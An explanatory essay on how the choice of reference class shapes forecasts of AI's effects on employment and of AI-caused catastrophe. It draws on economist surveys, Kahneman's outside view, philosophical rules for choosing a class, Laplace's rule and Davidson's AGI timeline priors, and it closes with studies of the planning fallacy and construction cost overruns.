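# Reference class disputes in labour economics and AI risk forecasting

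## Two debates that turn on a choice of comparison

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new case to predict its outcome from theirs. An insurer uses one when it prices a teenager's car policy from the accidents of other teenage drivers. The method is hard to apply when people agree about the past but disagree about which part of it the new case resembles. Two current debates about artificial intelligence (AI) have this problem.

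Economists debate whether AI will bring lasting unemployment or lower wages, and they look for clues in what earlier machines did to workers. Forecasters who study large-scale risks debate whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover, and they have no earlier example to look at. People in both debates compare AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution or the arrival of a new species. Their choice of comparison can determine much of the forecast before they consider any evidence about AI itself.

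### The jobs question

According to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026), the University of Chicago's Clark Center for Global Markets asked its panel of prominent US economists in May 2026 whether the use of AI over the next ten years would lead to a substantial increase in unemployment rates in advanced countries. The Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* reports that almost two-thirds were uncertain, 9% agreed, 23% disagreed and 2% strongly disagreed, with more weight given to economists who were more confident in their answers. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley thought it too early to know, and added: "Past technological innovations have not. But this time could be different."

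Edlin's "past technological innovations" are a reference class. On Edlin's reading, none of them substantially raised unemployment, so the base rate, or how often that outcome occurred within the class, is zero. If AI belongs in the class, the base rate suggests that it won't substantially raise unemployment either, but Edlin declined to say whether it belongs.

Others on the panel drew on the past differently. In comments published with the Clark Center poll, Larry Samuelson of Yale expected AI to eliminate many types of job and open up many new ones, as earlier innovations had. José Scheinkman of Columbia compared AI to earlier technology and to the China shock, the surge of Chinese exports that put many American factory workers out of work in the 2000s. On that comparison, Scheinkman expected unemployment in countries with rigid wages, and stagnant or falling pay elsewhere. Erik Hurst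 of Chicago Booth objected to the outcome used in the question, writing that technologies that displace labour have historically led to falling participation and not to rising unemployment. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who are working or looking for work, and a person who gives up looking is no longer counted as unemployed. Edlin and Hurst can therefore both be right about the same history, because a base rate depends on which outcome is counted as well as on which cases are included.

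The panel was more certain about pay, with just over half agreeing or strongly agreeing that AI would hurt the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers and 13% disagreeing. Kenneth Judd of Stanford, answering a further question about education, wrote that the big change is that computers are becoming as smart as people, so being smarter than other people is no longer enough. Judd was comparing AI with rival workers, whereas Samuelson had compared it with earlier inventions.

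In a separate survey of more than 100 US economists and labour-market experts, sponsored by Indeed Hiring Lab, 52% expected AI to be at least a mild drag on employment over the next year, and 35% expected a net gain. This outlook is gloomier and covers a shorter period, but the two polls are compatible because a mild drag is much less severe than a substantial rise in unemployment.

Some economists have changed their comparison as the technology has changed. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago was sceptical when ChatGPT came out in 2022. In the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, Imas dated a change of mind to late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could work through a question step by step. Imas said AI might be an event on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or larger. Anton Korinek of the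 University of Virginia told the same reporter that the social safety net exists to help people through temporary shocks, and that this one might be permanent. But most economists who gave forecasts in March 2026 still expected growth close to its historical pattern.

### The catastrophe question

AI forecasters have fewer past cases to draw on than labour economists do. *Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, opens with an unnamed person's remark that nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff. The person concluded that any attempt to understand one must use "outside view considerations", roughly the record of other cases as opposed to the details of this one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and a takeoff is its rise from there to something far more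 capable. Kokotajlo thought this reasoning was exactly backwards. If the world had seen many takeoffs, he argued, their record would be an excellent guide to the next one, and the method is weak because there have been none.

The unnamed speaker could reply that people who have never seen a takeoff have no tested theory of one either. But a theory can sometimes work without precedents. Engineers put a crew on the Moon with no earlier crewed landings to count, because they understood rockets and gravity well enough to calculate the trip. The two camps disagree in large part about whether anyone understands advanced AI that well, and the question came up again in a structured debate between sceptics and worried experts in 2023.

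In practice, nearly everyone estimates the risk from AI using the record of something else. One of Kokotajlo's sample sentences has a speaker torn between thinking of AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species. A forecaster who classes AI as a technology starts from a history with no human extinction, though nobody would be alive to read a history that included one. A forecaster who classes it as a new species starts from a history in which many species, but not humans, have gone extinct.

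### A textbook that took eight years

The terms "inside view" and "outside view" go back to a school textbook. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman persuaded officials in Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgement and decision making, and assembled a team to write it. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He then asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

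Seymour Fox, a member of the team, was an expert in curriculum development. Kahneman asked Fox to think of other teams that had set out to build a curriculum from scratch, and to picture them at the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished, and could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox rated it slightly below average. Fox had known all this, yet had written down a guess of about two years, like everyone else. The team carried on and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used the book.

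Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, drew the general lesson. People who make decisions tend to treat each problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past, and their forecasts come out too optimistic because they anchor on plans and scenarios. To forecast that way, from the details and causal workings of the present case, is to take the inside view. To take the outside view is to set those details aside and forecast from the outcomes of similar past cases. (Who coined the terms is slightly unclear. Kahneman credited a collaboration with Amos Tversky, while Dan Lovallo, in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, recalled coming up with them together with Kahneman in about 1993.)

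Kahneman's explanation of what went wrong is also the reason the outside view should work. The team extrapolated from the chapters it had already written, which were the easy ones, written when commitment was at its peak. It also left no room for trouble that nobody could name beforehand, which turned out to include divorces, illnesses and crises of coordination with bureaucracies. Each such event is too improbable to plan for, but the chance that something of the kind will hit a large project is high. The other teams' completion times already included delays from such events, so a forecaster who used those times did not have to foresee them.

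Kahneman wanted forecasters to start from the base rate and then adjust for the particular facts of the case. The base rate gives what he called a baseline prediction, the forecast a person would make knowing only the case's category. In his example, the baseline prediction for the height of a woman in New York City is the average height of women there, and the forecast should go up if the forecaster learns that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team.

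The story is weak evidence, since Fox's survey was one man's recollection and Kahneman himself called the accuracy of Fox's figures in this case a fluke. Kahneman argued instead on general grounds that the outside view gives a rough idea of the answer "if the reference class is properly chosen". Other teams writing a new curriculum were plainly the right comparison, and in Kahneman and Lovallo's telling, nobody present questioned their relevance. The only dispute, which went unspoken, was whether to act on the comparison. With AI, people disagree about which reference class is the right one.

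### One patient, two base rates

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn gave this example. Suppose that nine in ten English people who move to Madeira are worse off for it, and that nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) get better there. John Smith is English and has consumption. He should stay at home if we judge by the first group, but go if we judge by the second.

Suppose the records cover 1,000 English residents and 1,000 consumptive residents, with 50 people on both lists. All 50 might be among the 900 English people whom Madeira harmed and the 100 consumptives who did not improve. Or all 50 could be among the 100 English people who came to no harm and the 900 consumptives who got better. Both possibilities fit the two statistics, so the statistics put no limit on Smith's chances, however careful the arithmetic.

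This is the reference class problem. One case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data alone don't determine which to use. It often helps to narrow the class to the 50 people who share both of Smith's features, but each further detail (age, occupation, how far the disease has gone) shrinks the group and makes its average less reliable. Matching on every detail would leave only Smith, so somebody has to decide where to stop.

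Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the main theories of probability all face some version of the problem. These include frequentism, which defines a probability as a frequency within some class and is often the only theory philosophers blame, and subjectivism, which defines a probability as a person's degree of belief. If Hájek is right, a forecaster cannot avoid the problem by calling a 5% chance of catastrophe a personal judgement, because that judgement can also change with how the forecaster classifies the event.

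### Analogies and trends

People now use "outside view" to mean much more than reference class forecasting. Kokotajlo listed things people call the outside view, including deferring to expert surveys and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction, and guessed that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, a topic page on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists other senses, such as taking into account that other people have reached different conclusions. Kokotajlo objects that people now give these other methods credit that reference class forecasting earned. He would drop the terms "inside view" and "outside view" and name the method each time. That is probably too strict for terms so well established, but two of the methods on his list need to be distinguished from reference classes because people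 use them so often in both AI debates.

Analogy compares the case at hand with one or a few past cases. Kokotajlo describes it as a reference class held to lower standards, with a small sample and looser similarities. Trend extrapolation extends the past course of a single quantity. It needs no similar cases, but it assumes that whatever has driven the quantity so far will keep driving it.

To forecast whether AI will cause a lasting rise in unemployment, a reference class forecaster would list the labour-saving inventions of the past two centuries by some fixed rule and report the fraction that did so. Somebody arguing by analogy would pick one case, such as the microprocessor or the China shock, and argue that AI will have similar effects. Somebody extrapolating would plot the unemployment rate of recent graduates and extend the line. Many of the reference classes people propose for AI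 are analogies by this standard, because they contain so few cases. Lists of technologies as pervasive as electricity tend to be short, and only one species has ever built an industrial civilisation. An analogy can still show that an outcome is possible or suggest a mechanism to look for, but it cannot supply a base rate.

### What AI can do at the end of 2026

Comparing AI with anything else also requires a clear picture of AI itself, which has changed quickly. On 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released new versions of its strongest public models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic 2026) reports that during testing they produced complete, working designs for three electronic devices, answered two open questions about black holes, and translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours of work. Eleven days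 later the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

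The labour market has moved much less. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that the expected layoffs did not come, though Goldman Sachs considers them delayed and expects a market with little hiring and little firing to last another year. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied a group that many people expected AI to affect first. Using US survey data for June, July and August 2026, they found no spike in graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young workers without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change that result. They did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely. One summer is a short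 test, and a year or two of calm would fit both the view that AI resembles earlier machines and the view that its effects are late.

### The candidates

Edlin and Samuelson had in mind the class of earlier automation, from power looms to microprocessors. A narrower class is general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the Internet as examples, and counts AI among them. Some writers look at the rare jumps in the growth rate of the whole economy, which came with the adoption of farming and then with the Industrial Revolution.

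Another group of comparisons treats AI as a newcomer. Economists have asked whether human workers are now in the position of horses when engines arrived, or of native-born workers when migrants enter the labour market. People worried about extinction more often compare AI's arrival to one species meeting a more capable one. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI to nuclear weapons and to the Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops, animals, people and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Some forecasters hold that AI has no good reference class and that forecasting it requires other methods.

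## Rules for choosing a reference class

A forecaster with this many candidates needs a way to choose that doesn't depend on the forecast each class produces. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several rules, mostly with insurance, medicine and the courts in mind. These rules are much harder to apply to AI, because those fields have thousands of recorded cases and AI does not.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

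The best-known rule comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in 1949 that the right choice is "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". John Venn's 1866 book already contained most of the idea. In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn splits the rule into two parts and illustrates them with a neighbour's dog, Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas, that is a reason to put the chance that Flint has them at 5%. That reason no longer holds if Flint is a dachshund and a reliable figure for dachshunds differs from 5%.

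As with John Smith, narrowing a class brings it closer to the case but leaves fewer members to count, which makes the estimate less precise. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a video on which 18 of 20 cars run a red light, so the chance that any one driver ran it is 90%. A standard 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 70% to 97%. With 180 cars out of 200, it would run from about 85% to 93%. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so cutting a class to a tenth of its size makes the estimate roughly three times less precise.

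A forecaster of AI's effect on jobs could start with all labour-saving machines, then narrow the class to machines that took over mental work, then to computers, and then to the language models that companies have sold since about 2022. Language models are the closest match to the AI of the next ten years. But nobody has yet seen how they affect employment over ten years, so a forecaster who follows Reichenbach has to go back to computers, which have decades of good statistics but are arguably a single case.

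Reichenbach's rule also gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither lies inside the other. Thorn supposes that 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve, and that nobody has figures for dachshunds, which are both. Reichenbach advised making no judgement in such cases, but Thorn thinks it reasonable to conclude that a particular dachshund's chance of living to twelve is between 40% and 60%. Franklin gives a more extreme example, in which 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and asks whether Jones, a Texan philosopher, is one. Franklin calls the problem unsolved and warns that any way of combining two such figures is unreliable.

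The catastrophe debate looks more like the Jones case than the Flint case. AI is a technology and may also be a newly arrived intelligent agent, and we know of nothing else that is both. If the rate is close to zero in one class and one-half in the other, the interval between them includes most of the opinions people in the debate hold.

Some people avoid choosing a reference class by saying that AI is unlike anything before it, which amounts to proposing a class of one. The philosopher Henry Kyburg argued that such a class gives no reason to abandon the rate for a broader one. If a class contains only one dog, Flint, all anyone knows about its rate is that it lies between 0 and 1, and that is too vague to replace the rate for dogs in general. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks AI is unique still has to show that one of its unusual features changes the rate. This is a fair demand,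 though Thorn argues that Kyburg's rule is too lenient and sometimes lets a forecaster keep a broad class that the narrower evidence ought to rule out.

### Classes that no relevant feature divides

The philosopher Wesley Salmon instead proposed using the broadest class that is homogeneous, meaning that no relevant feature splits it into parts with different rates. Dogs are not a homogeneous class for lifespan, because breeds differ. Thorn points out that the two rules are closely related, because a reliable figure for dachshunds that differs from the figure for dogs also shows that dogs are not homogeneous.

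Salmon's forecaster has to decide which features are relevant. Franklin counts a feature as relevant if it correlates with the outcome, so that cases with it tend to turn out differently from cases without it. In an American case of the 1990s, a court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had carried through JFK airport on seven trips before his arrest. The estimate came from the average load of other Nigerian smugglers caught at JFK in the same period. Shonubi worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but there was no reason to think that toll collectors carry more or less heroin than other smugglers. Franklin's reference class contains the cases that share every relevant feature, and if there are too few of them, the forecaster uses wider classes.

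This test has a defect when applied to AI. Suppose that no earlier technology caused lasting mass unemployment. Then every subset of earlier technologies, such as the machines that replaced muscle, also has a rate of zero. No feature correlates with the outcome, so the class passes as homogeneous. It would pass even if the one feature that mattered were the ability to do nearly all human work, because no earlier machine had it. The same problem arises with extinction. Economists can partly avoid it by studying outcomes that did vary, such as wages or the survival of particular trades, and asking which features of a technology were associated with losses.

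### Choosing a class as statisticians choose a curve

Cheng, a law professor, worried in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009) that lawyers could produce any number they liked by choosing the reference class. In Cheng's example, a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, whose background risk is low. The company's lawyers point out that she smokes. A jury's common sense would rule out an absurd class, such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, but neither side would propose one, and common sense is little help in choosing between plausible classes. Arguments about AI often go the same way, which people call reference class tennis.

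Cheng argues that statisticians have already solved this kind of problem in fitting curves to data. Suppose a researcher wants to predict students' grades from the hours they study. A very wiggly curve can pass close to every data point, but only by following random noise, so it predicts new students' grades badly. A straight line may miss a real bend. Statisticians therefore score curves with a formula that rewards closeness to the data and penalises complexity. Cheng compares a very narrow reference class to the wiggly curve and a very broad one to a straight line that misses the bend. A court can score the two classes that the parties propose in the same way and use the better one. Cheng does not claim that this finds the best possible class, which may be impossible, but a court only has to choose between the two proposed. Franklin considers the method workable, but adds that statisticians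 have rival methods and still disagree about why any of them succeeds.

Two people who disagree about AI need only to compare reference classes, but Cheng's method cannot settle which class AI belongs in. Suppose an analyst puts inventions and meetings between species into one dataset and records which of them ended in an extinction. Any reasonable score would favour splitting the dataset in two, since some meetings between species have ended in extinction and no invention has ended humanity. Both people would accept that split and still disagree about which half AI belongs in, because AI has no outcome yet to score.

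*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) shows that the reference class problem gets easier for anyone who makes many predictions at once. If two models that predict which patients will return to hospital pass every check but disagree about a large number of patients, those patients form a reference class of their own, and their actual readmissions will show that at least one model is wrong about them. An analyst can correct that model and repeat the process until few disagreements are left. Economists could try something similar across hundreds of occupations if one comparison predicted losses where another predicted gains. The method does not help with a single case, so it does not help forecasters of existential catastrophe, who have only one.

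### Does it help to call the number a belief?

Calling a 5% chance of catastrophe a personal belief does not avoid the reference class problem because, as Hájek argues, subjectivists face a dilemma. Some require only that a person's degrees of belief be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. This view needs no reference class, but it makes 5% and 95% equally acceptable, and it is hard to see why anyone should act on either. Hájek calls accounts like this "no-theory theories". Other subjectivists also require beliefs to match known frequencies where there are any, so they have to choose a reference class to decide which frequencies to match.

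Hájek makes similar arguments about the other interpretations of probability. On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases that are favourable, and it changes with how a person divides up the possibilities. On the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and it changes with how much of the surroundings a person includes in the set-up.

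Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. John Smith then has one chance of doing badly in Madeira given that he is English and another given that he has consumption, and the two don't contradict each other. This removes the puzzle about what probabilities are but, as Hájek accepts, not the practical problem of which one Smith should use to decide whether to go.

Thorn thinks that people who call the reference class problem fatal to objective forecasting give up too early, because they usually do no more than describe it. He also thinks Hájek's scepticism about drawing probabilities from frequencies rests on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version of the method. A better theory might specify which statistics are relevant. This reply is reasonable for dogs and drivers but weaker for AI, where no single class is narrowest, because Thorn's article doesn't treat such cases in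 detail. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) accepts that switching interpretations of probability doesn't help, and concludes that the real task is to work out which objective considerations should constrain a person's beliefs.

### Moving a hunch towards the average

Once a forecaster has picked a class, there is still the question of how far to trust the details of the case. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, set out a procedure in five steps, which they published in a journal in 1979. The forecaster

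1. picks a reference class,
2. estimates the average outcome in that class and how widely outcomes vary,
3. makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand,
4. judges how predictable such outcomes are, and
5. moves the intuitive estimate towards the class average, and moves it further the less predictable the outcome is.

The last step has a formula:

forecast = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

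The correlation between intuitive estimates and actual outcomes, r, is 0 if hunches are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. Kahneman and Tversky's example is an editor who likes a manuscript better than 95% of similar novels and so expects it to sell better than 95% of them. Suppose that such novels sell 10,000 copies on average, that the editor's hunch is 50,000, and that r is 0.3. The forecast is 10,000 + 0.3 × (50,000 − 10,000), or 22,000 copies.

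They also saw the trade-off between broad and narrow classes. For predicting a new novel's sales, all hardcover novels are a large but mixed class. The same author's earlier books are a more natural comparison, but the new one could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them, so they suggested that books on the same topic might be best. When cases look too different to compare, they proposed changing the measure. Averaging the costs of development projects in different industries makes no sense, but the percentage by which each project overran its budget is comparable.

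Under this formula, the harder an outcome is to predict, the more the forecast depends on the choice of class. Suppose r is 0.2, so the class average gets 80% of the weight, and an economist has a hunch that AI will raise unemployment by 10 percentage points within a decade. If the class is past automation and its average effect is zero, the forecast is a rise of 2 points. If the class is sudden economic shocks and their average effect is 4 points, the forecast is a rise of 5.2 points. (All of these numbers are made up.) This is awkward because people argue most about which class to use when outcomes are hard to predict.

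Finding r is also a problem. An editor can look up old hunches and old sales, but nobody has a record of hunches about existential catastrophe and how they turned out. Kahneman and Tversky listed the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia as essentially unique problems, where an expert has to rely on the details of the case. They also noted that nobody had yet evaluated their procedure systematically. Researchers have since found some evidence that base rates improve forecasts, mostly on questions with much shorter horizons.

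### Laplace's rule and what counts as a trial

If the event has never happened in the class, its base rate is zero, but a forecast of zero is too confident after a handful of cases. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace addressed this problem with the example of someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past n days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and assumed beforehand that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Updating on the n sunrises gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the sun will rise tomorrow, and so 1/(n + 2) that it won't. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

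Under Laplace's rule of succession, an event that has not occurred in n trials has a 1/(n + 2) chance of occurring on the next trial and a k/(n + k + 1) chance of occurring at least once in the next k trials.

Suppose that new technology has never yet caused lasting mass unemployment, and a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that AI will. Counting three waves of automation (steam, electricity and computers, say) gives 1/5, or 20%. Counting 24 general-purpose technologies, going back to the domestication of plants, gives 1/26, or about 4%. Counting the 200 years since the early factories gives 1/202 for next year and 20/221, or about 9%, for the next twenty years.

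All three forecasters agree that the event has never happened. Their answers differ because they define a trial differently, and each definition implies a different source of risk. If each technology carries a fixed risk, AI's risk is the same whether it spreads in five years or fifty. The chance rises with the length of the forecast if the risk instead comes with each year, and the number of inventions is then irrelevant. Counting the same period in months instead of years changes little, since 2,400 months without the event also give about a 9% chance over the next 240.

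The 20% estimate is the least reliable. Laplace's rule gives a probability of one-half before any trial, which is equivalent to adding two imaginary observations to the real ones. Three real cases are not enough to move the estimate far from one-half.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The same difficulties came up in a well-known attempt to forecast AGI, Davidson's (2021) *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had built AGI yet. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. The obvious way to start is to treat each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, as a failed trial. With 64 failures by the end of 2020 and 16 years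 to go, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejected that figure because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is too high for an ambitious research project. Counting the first decade in months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%, although nothing about the research has changed.

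Davidson kept the updating but replaced the starting point of one-half with a lower one based on reference classes. A prior is a probability held before seeing some piece of evidence, and this one is "semi-informative" because it uses a little information about similar projects and none about the state of AI. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, then in Davidson's preferred version the chance after n failed years is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2. When the starting chance is low, a few decades of failure change it little. If N is 300, the 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

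Davidson drew on four classes to set the first-year chance. In the table, the last column applies the formula to each.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's view of the class | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | about 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | most informative | 4% or 12% |
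| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | weakly informative | below 9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative | below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative | 6% |

Davidson's reference classes for AGI show the trade-off between resemblance and data. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. Research fields with ambitious goals are the closest match, but Davidson's list of 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, leaves out the fields that failed. Davidson had to guess at a correction. The class of transformative developments has perhaps two members, or none if members must match AGI's likely impact. Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak, settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100,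 and thought that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

The definition of a trial again made a large difference. Counting years gave the 4%. Counting percentage increases in total researcher-years gave 8%, and counting increases in the computing power behind the largest AI systems gave 15%, because both were growing fast and the years before 2036 would contain many more trials. The starting date can matter as well. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since then, would cut the 4% to about 0.2%. Davidson replied that a year in the ancient world saw far less technical progress than a year today, and that weighting each year by economic growth brings the figure back up to about 3%. Davidson then combined the three kinds of trial, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8%, with a plausible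 range from 1% to 18%.

Those numbers are now out of date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that by early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power placed their central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. Davidson's method left out evidence about how close AI had come to AGI. Davidson listed that as a weakness and thought it made the near-term figures too high, since the AI of 2021 was nowhere near AGI. In 2026 the omission more plausibly makes them too low. The class of conjectures shows how quickly a base rate can go out of date. The rate of 1/170 a year describes mathematicians working without AI, and in November 2026, as Williams reported, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

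The method is still useful for finding out what a confident sceptic has to believe. On Davidson's analysis, 64 years of failure could not justify a 2021 estimate that put the chance of AGI by 2036 far below 5%. Anyone who gave that estimate must have thought from the outset that the project would probably take centuries. But the method forecasts only when AGI will arrive, so accepting its answer doesn't commit anyone to a view of how AGI would affect employment or human survival.

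### Combining several classes

Davidson used several classes instead of choosing one. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, had argued for this approach in general in 2013. He wanted people to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", because there is nearly always more than one. He argued that a forecaster should make a prediction from each of several classes, weight the predictions by how relevant each class seems, and combine them. People do this without noticing when they choose a restaurant in an unfamiliar city based on its online reviews, a friend's opinion and how much they like the type of food.

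If we treat the three answers from Laplace's rule as estimates of the chance that AI will cause lasting mass unemployment, weighting them equally gives about 11%. Adding a fourth class that implies 50%, with a tenth of the total weight, raises the combined figure to about 15%. Each side can see how much its preferred class changes the forecast, and they can make one without first settling which class is right.

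Taking a weighted average across reference classes works less well for very unlikely or very disputed outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives 99% of the weight to a class in which the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, and 1% to a class in which it is 30%. The combined chance is about 0.31%, and nearly all of it comes from the second class. Raising that class's weight to 2% would almost double the forecast, and few people can say whether the weight should be 1% or 2%.

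There is also an objection in principle, that choosing the classes and their weights requires a judgement about how AI works, which is the inside view again. I think it is correct, but the exercise is still worthwhile. A forecaster who writes down the classes and weights before working out what they imply has less room to pick the ones that give a welcome answer, and other people can see exactly which weight they would change.

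## What forecasting experiments show about the outside view

Psychologists, project researchers and an American intelligence agency have tested whether forecasts improve when people start from the record of similar cases. This is part of a larger question, which the rules for choosing a class don't settle by themselves: whether people who follow those rules forecast better.

### Students and their deadlines

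Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students in Canada who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The planning fallacy is the confident belief that your own project will go to plan, even though you know that most similar projects ran late. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56, and fewer than a third finished by the date they gave. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. The researchers also asked for a date that assumed everything went as badly as it could, and only about half the students finished by then.

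Students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. The predictions were useful for judging who would finish first, but they were poor estimates of how long the work would take. A base rate can correct errors in the estimated times.

In another experiment, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish their coursework. On average, 71% of their thoughts were plans for the work ahead, and only 7% concerned their own past projects. Buehler and colleagues then tried to get students to draw on their past experience. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer exercise, due in one or two weeks, and randomly divided them into three groups. The first group predicted when they would finish. The second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. The third group did the same,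 then worked out when they would finish this exercise if they followed their usual pattern, and described how they might come to finish it then.

| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled the past and applied it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

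Remembering past tasks made almost no difference to students' predictions of when they would finish a new one. When they applied those memories to the new task, their optimism disappeared, but their predictions were no more accurate, because they now guessed too late about as often as too early. The outside view corrected a shared bias but did not reduce the spread of the errors. This limits its use for forecasts of AI catastrophe, which have no track record to show whether they tend to be too high or too low.

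The students' records were also not quite the right reference class. They usually finished coursework about a day before it was due but finished this exercise much earlier, so anyone who had copied the record exactly would have been far too pessimistic. In a last experiment, observers predicting when somebody else would finish relied more on past experience than people predicting for themselves, and their predictions were too late.

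Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, also tested a more formal version of reference class forecasting, with 1,425 participants. The method made people less optimistic about their own projects in three of four studies. In two earlier studies, Friesdorf found that people who knew they tended to finish late were no less optimistic about their next project.

### Roads, railways and a tram

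The best-known practical use of the outside view is in construction. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) reports that rail projects cost on average 45% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more and roads 20% more. Costs mostly came in too high, and the forecasts hadn't improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argues that bad data would instead produce errors that scatter around zero and shrink as methods improve. He attributes some overruns to optimism and others to planners who knowingly understated costs to win funding.

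His remedy is to work out the distribution of cost overruns in a class of past projects, and raise the new estimate according to how much risk of an overrun the client will accept. Working with the consultancy Cowi for the UK Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg sorted transport schemes into categories, using statistical tests to check that the risk of overrun was similar within each. This is close to Salmon's rule of looking for a class that no relevant feature divides. The road class held 172 completed projects and put motorways together with cycle paths, which look very different but overran by similar proportions. From 2004 local authorities that wanted government money for transport schemes had to allow for optimism with these figures:

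| Type of project | Added to the estimate for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Added for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

For IT systems, the guidance gave a range of 10% to 200% because nobody had a distribution of past results. Flyvbjerg allowed managers to add less only if they had evidence that they were significantly better at estimating costs than the people behind the earlier projects.

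The first recorded use was on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter estimated about £320 million, consisting of £255 million in basic costs and a 25% allowance for risk and optimism. The engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail figures, and got £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Edinburgh instead opened a single line in 2014, combining parts of two planned ones, for £776 million against a budget of £545 million. The promoter was plainly too optimistic, but nobody can check Arup's estimates because the plan changed.

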